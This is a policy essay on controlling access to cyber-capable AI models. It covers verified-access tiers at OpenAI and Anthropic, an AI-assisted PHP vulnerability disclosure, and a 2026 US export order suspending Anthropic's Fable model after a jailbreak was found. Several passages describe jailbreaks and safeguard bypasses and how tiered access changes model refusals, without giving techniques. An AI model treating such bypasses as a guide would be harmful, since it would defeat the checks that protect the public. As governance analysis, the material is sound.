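OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Each account slightly favors the company that gave it, since OpenAI sells models and Calif sells expertise.

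Other people soon found the same flaws. Calif reported them on 11 August, Google's Wiz team on 24 August, and OpenAI's researchers on 18 September, according to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). Later, one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software supplier Chainguard, said his team found the bugs that same night with a leading model. A criminal who heard the hint could have tried the same thing.

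The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, before the planned release of the fix, and the PHP Foundation announced that it would bring the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit. The next morning, Chainguard shipped packages containing the fix more than six hours before the official release, so attackers could study the fix while most PHP users had nothing to install. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

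By 30 October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, Ferreira (2026) gave a much darker picture in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, under a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". The danger hadn't passed. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched, and a scan that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP too old to receive a patch.

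Calif's and Wiz's reports came only 13 days apart, so a 19-day interruption could have changed who found the flaws first, and the next finder might not have been a security company. Both companies used GPT-5.6 Sol, so withdrawing it might have delayed them both. But the repair took ten weeks after the first report, and access to AI had not settled the argument in the two years before that.

### How verified access works

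Verified access began with a small invited group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to these partners and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its broader Cyber Verification Program.

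OpenAI started with a larger and less selective group. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, now part of the Daybreak product line, was open to individuals as well as companies from early on. It has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

| Step | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations for any tier, and individuals for Defense Access, the lowest | Individuals, companies and governments for Blue, but only companies for Red |
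| What the developer checks | Whether the work has a legitimate defensive purpose, plus strict security controls for Glasswing members | Identity, the organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do |
| What approval unlocks | Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration tests. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards | Blue covers code review, malware analysis and testing patches. Red adds penetration tests and specialised cyber models |
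| What the developer monitors or requires | Stored records of the customer's use | Monitoring for misuse, logins that resist phishing, and a ban on sharing access with outsiders |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to more closely vetted users, built a tool to do that.

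OpenAI picked these examples, but the boundary they illustrate is sensible. Unlike a test on a private server, which harms nobody, a test on a live address may be a crime unless the owner has agreed to it. OpenAI therefore has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

According to OpenAI, the extra permissions are off by default even after approval, and an administrator must switch them on for particular staff or projects. An attacker who takes over a marketing employee's account should therefore still face the ordinary safeguards. The newest models need the most approval. Blue alone makes no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a company that wants GPT-6 Cyber must pass a separate review and list the network addresses it will connect from.

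Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the tiers work roughly as Anthropic intends. The Hacker News reports results on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks:

| Access to Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as with no safeguards, so verified access at that tier fully restores the model's performance, at least on this test. A team with Defense Access gets little more done than the public. The choice of tier therefore matters a great deal, though the small gain from Defense Access isn't necessarily a fault, because the tasks presumably resemble attacks.

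### Who takes part, and what they have found

OpenAI's scheme is far bigger than Glasswing, which had about 200 participants in June. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI as saying it has reached the thousands of defenders and hundreds of teams planned in April. OpenAI's best-known result is the PHP discovery, but trusted access can't have contributed much to it if Calif used only what anyone could buy.

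Glasswing's numbers are much larger. Its partners verified 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Of the total, more than 33,000 were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times greater, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since the partners who found the most flaws had the most reason to reply.

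Critics have focused on how few of the flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of findings in open-source software. By November the list had 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had gained nearly 12,000 entries but only 15 fixes. The security writer Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

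In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of this criticism but points out that the public list covers only open-source software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and then quietly repairs it, the repair doesn't appear on the list. Glasswing may have done the most good through these private repairs, but outsiders can't count them.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or software makers may have repaired them in time, so the low number doesn't show whether the defensive programme succeeded.

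### Small maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, and verified access has served them least well. At first they could get Mythos only if Anthropic chose them. Now Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access from individuals, including open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. OpenAI offers individuals its Blue tier. Neither company lets individuals apply for its next tier up, so the model may still refuse to help a lone researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical project, as Calif did with PHP.

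Maintainers also have to read and respond to the reports that better-equipped organisations send them, including false alarms. VulnCheck reports that the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool used by many programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund gives out credits for using Claude, which can help maintainers write patches but don't pay a salary. The PHP Foundation wants a different kind of support and has asked the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

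Products such as Claude Security, which give customers Mythos's results without access to the model, could help people who will never pass a vetting process. They aren't perfectly safe, because anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it as their own, even though Anthropic intends the scans for code the customer owns. For now, only companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security.

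### Foreign researchers and the burden of proof

Foreign defenders' access to Mythos-class models may still depend on the U.S. government. In August Anthropic said that it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", which will understandably protect American infrastructure first. But a flaw in PHP affects systems in both Lyon and Chicago, and a researcher in either city might find it. Anyone in a country where Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't sell has no scheme to apply to.

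Eligible applicants face a good deal of paperwork. At OpenAI, an administrator has to submit a company's application and then configure access separately for each project. Anthropic requires applicants to let it store their data, so a firm that has arranged for it to keep nothing needs a separate workspace. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons not to want records of its security weaknesses on someone else's servers. A large bank can assign staff to all this, but a three-person charity probably can't. An organisation that has just discovered an intruder also can't wait for its application to be reviewed.

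These checks establish who someone is but are much worse at predicting what that person will do. An approved user can turn dishonest or lose a password, and the outsiders who accessed Mythos in April did so without passing any vetting. The stored records and login rules exist because the first check will sometimes fail.

### The power to choose who is trusted

A company that decides who gets the best security tools also influences which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with access can find flaws that its rivals miss and can tell its customers so.

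The published criteria leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It reasonably considers an applicant's identity and intended use, but it also considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known company can demonstrate more easily than a talented student. OpenAI also states that no purchase or contract guarantees access. That stops rich customers from buying access, but it gives a rejected applicant little basis for challenging the decision.

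Some discretion is unavoidable, because attackers would learn how to satisfy an exact published checklist and because the developer has to answer for a bad choice. The developer could still publish how many people apply, how many it rejects and how long they wait, broken down by country and size of organisation, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. When it replaced Glasswing with the three tiers six months later, applicants still applied to Anthropic.

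## Who can order a model withdrawn, and by what procedure?

The United States has no federal law written for withdrawing an AI model. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, brought about a withdrawal by requiring Anthropic to get an export licence, but it is doubtful whether export law allows this. The European Commission has explicit power to have a model withdrawn, but under the original timetable of the EU's AI Act it could not use that power until August. By early December Congress had passed none of the several proposals before it.

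### The letter and its legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to models and access to them unprecedented.

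According to the copy that Bloomberg saw, the licence requirement covered every destination in the world and would last "until further notice".

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

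Lutnick cited that ground. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his concern that military-intelligence users in such countries could deploy the models. He named a legal category of risk but gave no facts to show that Fable fell into it.

The regulation is also much narrower than the order. It covers the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, and the development, operation or upkeep of military equipment that supports them. It does not cover a ransomware gang or a French bank. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Lutnick cited this rule for a ban on all foreign nationals. His best defence is that the rule also covers "diversion", such as a Russian officer using an account opened in Paris, and that developers are bad at detecting borrowed accounts. But the same reasoning would support a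 worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service a spy might find useful.

Under the rule, officials must also review licence applications "with a presumption of denial", so Anthropic had little prospect of getting the licence it needed to keep serving foreign customers.

Lutnick's second ground was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The Act, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But these controls apply to technology that several agencies have already identified together, in a process that includes public comment.

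Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process. It was one of 12 questions they put to him in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked what evidence he had, whether officials had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and what would get the order lifted.

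In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported. He was comparing such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. His testimony doesn't settle whether anyone had identified Fable as an emerging technology in the way the 2018 Act describes. But the Commerce Department might not need that second ground if the military-intelligence rule is enough by itself.

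### How a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the immigration status of every user in America, and even that might not have been enough for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a deemed export can occur when a foreign employee or contractor uses a model indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that passes requests to it. Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties and had no time to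 prepare, so its only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

Lutnick could have limited the order to the countries named in the military-intelligence rule. That would have changed little in China, where Anthropic already refused to sell.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The answer depends on what Anthropic supposedly exports: the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

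The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on servers, so ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A model's answers can also be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, and Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who has a model write code for a missile guidance system. This theory supports blocking such answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking two whole models, since most of their answers have nothing to do with controlled items.

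Lutnick's order therefore depends largely on the third theory, that access is itself an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, access counts as an export only if there is a "release", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it. Someone who asks Fable to repair a program sees the repair but never the weights or Fable's own code. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

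In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so the vote supports his reading but doesn't prove it.

The department could reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, which Anthropic has criticized more vocally than most. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that computers run. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release of the technology just because they could be used for distillation.

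This argument is convincing for a foreign student in Boston who uses Fable for homework. It is less convincing for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the country. The department still has to show that something controlled crosses the border, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that what crosses is access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

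Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. That defence is weaker because the weights were never public. But if the department treats using Fable as receiving its technology, then Anthropic had arguably published that technology by offering Fable to everyone.

Another limit protects "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this as a restriction on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. However, the emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited excludes whatever that sanctions provision protects, so the limit may apply to his second ground. Whether a model's answers count as informational materials is a new question.

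Harvard Law Review concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain", and Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible. The legal basis looks strongest for foreign employees who handle the model's weights and weakest for foreigners in America who only type questions. Most of the people affected were customers, so the doubts apply to the main part of the order.

### What appeal Anthropic had

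Anthropic could have appealed, but the appeal would have gone to Under Secretary Kessler, who ranks below the official who signed the letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives an affected company 45 days to appeal. Kessler must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons, and his decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. An appeal would at least have required a written explanation of why the government wanted Fable restricted. Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence.

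Courts offer companies less help here than against most federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code, decisions made under the 2018 Act are exempt from the main law that lets people challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing they judged the evidence badly. Officials may also show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

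Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the filing, so an injunction would have had little effect.

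### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set up a different procedure by executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

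Anthropic released Fable a week after Trump signed the order, when the framework was not due for almost two more months. The framework would not have settled the dispute anyway, because the order covers testing before release and contains no procedure for responding when a safeguard fails afterwards.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick then imposed a licence requirement on two frontier models. This did not contradict the order's wording, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer reading the order on 3 June could reasonably have concluded that they wouldn't need permission to sell a model. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in Transformer, argued that developers now needed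 that permission.

Kessler's testimony made the framework look less voluntary. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. Before GPT-5.6's wide release in July, OpenAI gave the government a preview that *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes as "government-mandated". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the order voluntary "in form". A company that refuses an early test risks a letter like Anthropic's, and it can't know in advance what would prompt one.

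### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick ended the controls in two letters that explain little more than the original one. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios noted that he did not elaborate. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". In the 30 June letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, he added that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

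Anthropic published a fuller list of four commitments that day:

- **Early access.** Government testers get models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also join the vulnerability clearing house set up by the June executive order.
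- **Joint research.** Anthropic will create dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation standards.

These commitments would probably make another surprise less likely, since officials would know the model and its safeguards before launch. Anthropic says that some of them reflect work it was already doing. They are also vague about the issues that caused the trouble in June. They include no deadline for repairing a jailbreak, no conditions under which Anthropic would take a model down at the government's request, and no neutral party to settle a disagreement about severity. They apply only to Anthropic, which asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all developers.

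### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with the request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding, which would be firmer than Anthropic's blog post.

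The company also has more rights than Anthropic had in June. The Act takes them from EU product law, which requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear from the company afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Act leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can request mitigation measures, but it sets no such threshold for withdrawal. The Commission's powers apply to the European market, so a company could comply by restricting access based on users' location, without checking their nationality. Users elsewhere might keep access to the model.

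### The proposals before Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ most in how early the government would intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might still not know in advance exactly what was required. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers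 liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Fable dispute. Officials knew about Fable beforehand, and UK AISI had already found a jailbreak. A regulator that approved a model would still have to decide what to do when someone found another jailbreak. Evaluators inside the company might help more at that point, because they could reproduce the jailbreak the same day.

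Anthropic has been promoting a different bill, whose confidential text Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

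The leaked text is hard to reconcile with a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds "to present unacceptable risks". A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent or catastrophic. Under the leaked text, if someone found a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable and no one had yet used it, officials might have to wait for signs of an attack before they could persuade a judge. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding would have fallen far short of the leaked text's standard.

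| Procedure | Who decides | What they need to show | Speed | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | The commerce secretary | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, with no public evidence | Immediate | An appeal to the under secretary, and limited court review |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally after at least ten working days, sooner if urgent | A hearing, then the EU courts |
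| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | That the model is dangerous, with evaluations to inform the decision | Before release under MONITOR, while most of SAFE AI would start only after 18 months | The courts, by default, unless Congress exempts the regulator as it did export control |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | As fast as a judge will hear the case | The company can contest the evidence in court |

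### Acting fast and setting a standard first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting quickly. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later, because an attacker needs only a few hours and a hearing can take weeks. Only export control let officials act the same day, and a published standard might not have covered a danger its drafters hadn't foreseen.

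Critics object that nobody could check whether the emergency was real. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, also in Transformer, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Without a standard, developers can't prepare for an order, and officials can single out a company they dislike. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies for the ones it finds.

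CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, and only then choose a response proportionate to the risk. Testing other models would provide the comparison the four House members asked for and make it harder to defend singling out one developer.

A standing process would also be faster than an improvised one, so officials wouldn't always have to choose between speed and evidence. When they can't wait, Congress could let them suspend a model for a week on a stated ground, and require an independent test and a judge's approval for anything longer. Under such a rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, but the government would have had to explain to a judge why Fable should stay offline after 19 June.

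## Which commercial and geopolitical interests can access decisions serve?

A restriction on an AI model can protect the public and also help a rival, earn the developer money, punish a critic or favour one country's industry. Of seven prominent restrictions from 2025 and 2026, only the order against Fable 5 clearly began with a jailbreak. Almost everyone who took a side in that dispute stood to gain from it, but no public evidence shows that anyone invented a concern.

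### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why sincere and self-interested people often support the same rule. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, especially on a Sunday. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had a reason to support those politicians quietly.

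Self-interest often affects the details of a rule more than its purpose. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require new coal-fired power stations to clean their exhaust, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, which the stations could have achieved more cheaply by switching fuel. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states preferred a rule that kept their customers from switching. Similarly, a good classifier might satisfy someone worried about a jailbreak, while a competitor would gain more if the model were withdrawn.

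Yandle's account doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong, or that a rule is bad just because someone profits from it. An organisation can also have both moral and commercial motives. Anthropic may sincerely fear powerful AI and still benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to work for its own benefit. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traces the quarrel to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. The accusation is economically plausible, but a benefit to Anthropic alone would not show that the fear was insincere. The events of June 2026 also showed that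 government controls can be very expensive for a company that has asked for them.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and rival

Amazon had much more to lose than to gain from a long shutdown of Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026. Outside estimates put Amazon's share of Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a 15% stake would be worth about $145 billion, and every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.4 billion on paper. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

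Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Its Nova models are direct rivals to Claude, and TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* reports that Amazon has put about $2 billion more into OpenAI than into Anthropic. If Fable's customers moved to Nova or OpenAI, Amazon would recover part of its loss. Trump seemed to have this rivalry in mind when he told Axios that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. He was answering a question about Amazon's concerns, so he may have meant Amazon in both roles, or he may have meant another company as well. The five unnamed companies that also called officials may have included direct competitors of Anthropic.

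Jassy was reportedly concerned about every leading model, and Amazon warned Anthropic early. This is hard to reconcile with an attempt to help Nova or OpenAI, because a company trying to sabotage a rival would more likely have criticised only that rival and given it no warning.

Amazon's conduct better fits its interest in preventing AI-assisted attacks. It runs computers for a large share of the world's businesses and many government agencies, so a wave of such attacks would hurt it directly. If it had kept quiet and criminals had then used the technique against its customers, it would have had to explain its silence. It also had an interest in being useful to an administration that buys its services. Jassy could have acted on these interests without wanting an export ban. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected one, though they thought he almost certainly knew that Anthropic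 and the administration got on badly. One Amazon engineer told them that colleagues were joking about having "snitched".

Other developers faced a weaker competitor for 19 days, but they also learned that the government could issue a similar order against them. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that such an order would cost it billions in revenue. That fear may be why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nothing publicly about the dispute, even though he had a commercial reason to welcome it.

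### The charge of retaliation

The administration had already punished Anthropic once. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported on 27 February that Trump had then announced that the government would stop using the company's products, and that the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". The label kept Claude out of military contracts, and no American company had received it before. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and went to court.

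*The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the case that the June order continued the government's punishment of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the supply-chain label, finding "no legitimate basis to infer" that Anthropic might become a saboteur. With that punishment on hold, the government then declared Anthropic's new model a threat. The day after the order, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out. Brown also found it suspicious that officials considered the model too dangerous for a Canadian but safe enough for any American.

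Her last point is weaker than it looks, because the order did in practice take the model away from Americans, and one official said this was the aim. The judge's ruling is better evidence. It was only preliminary and concerned a different department's decision, but it makes retaliation a realistic possibility, because a court had already found reason to think that officials had acted against the company without a proper basis. Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but not that he was involved in the order, and none of the detailed accounts of 12 June gives him a role.

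According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that anyone who tied the order to the earlier disputes was wrong, and that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and considered the problem easy to fix. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Both have a stake in the matter, but some of the surrounding events support their account. The White House had been making peace with Anthropic for weeks. By the start of May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) was reporting that it was slowly moving towards letting the company back into government, because its best models were too powerful to ignore. The NSA was using Mythos Preview, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the shutdown was not believed to have affected the agency's copy. The controls also lasted only 19 days, and an administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept them in place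 for longer.

Officials had a separate grievance about security. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them foreign, that were to receive Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked, according to a source close to it. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

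If that account is right, some officials wanted the controls for a sincere security reason unrelated to autonomous weapons. It would also explain why Lutnick's letter dealt with foreign military intelligence, which has little to do with the Amazon report.

The administration's other complaints were mostly about attitude. In Fox Business, an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated". *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (Nguyen, 2026) reports another source's complaint that the two sides seemed to speak different languages. If attitude made the difference, a company with more friends in Washington might have got a few more days to repair the same fault. The order would then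 have depended on something other than the jailbreak, even if it fell short of revenge.

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't decide which explanation was right. Nolan reported that Ball wrote it might be "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A few days later, Ball called Anthropic "a political enemy of this Administration", partly by its own choice, and said that a company in that position needed to be extremely careful. Nguyen warns that officials under Trump have often leaked competing stories to protect themselves or damage colleagues, so different sources may be describing the motives of different factions rather than one motive shared by the whole administration.

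Jessica Tillipman, a law dean at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the June order does not change the legal basis of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the supply-chain label, but that either side could use it to support its case. Anthropic could present the order as part of a pattern of punishment, while the government could present it as proof that its worries about the company were real all along.

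### Anthropic's interest in a minor bypass

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it benefited from the impression that the model had extraordinary cyber abilities, but when officials threatened Fable in June, it benefited from the impression that the bypass had exposed nothing special. Sacks used this contrast against the company, arguing that it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

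The two positions are compatible if the bypass did not reach the model's strongest abilities. Anthropic's 12 June statement claimed that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market, not that the underlying model was ordinary. But the company had a strong incentive to adopt that interpretation before anyone had tested the technique on harder software, and its first description left out the exploit.

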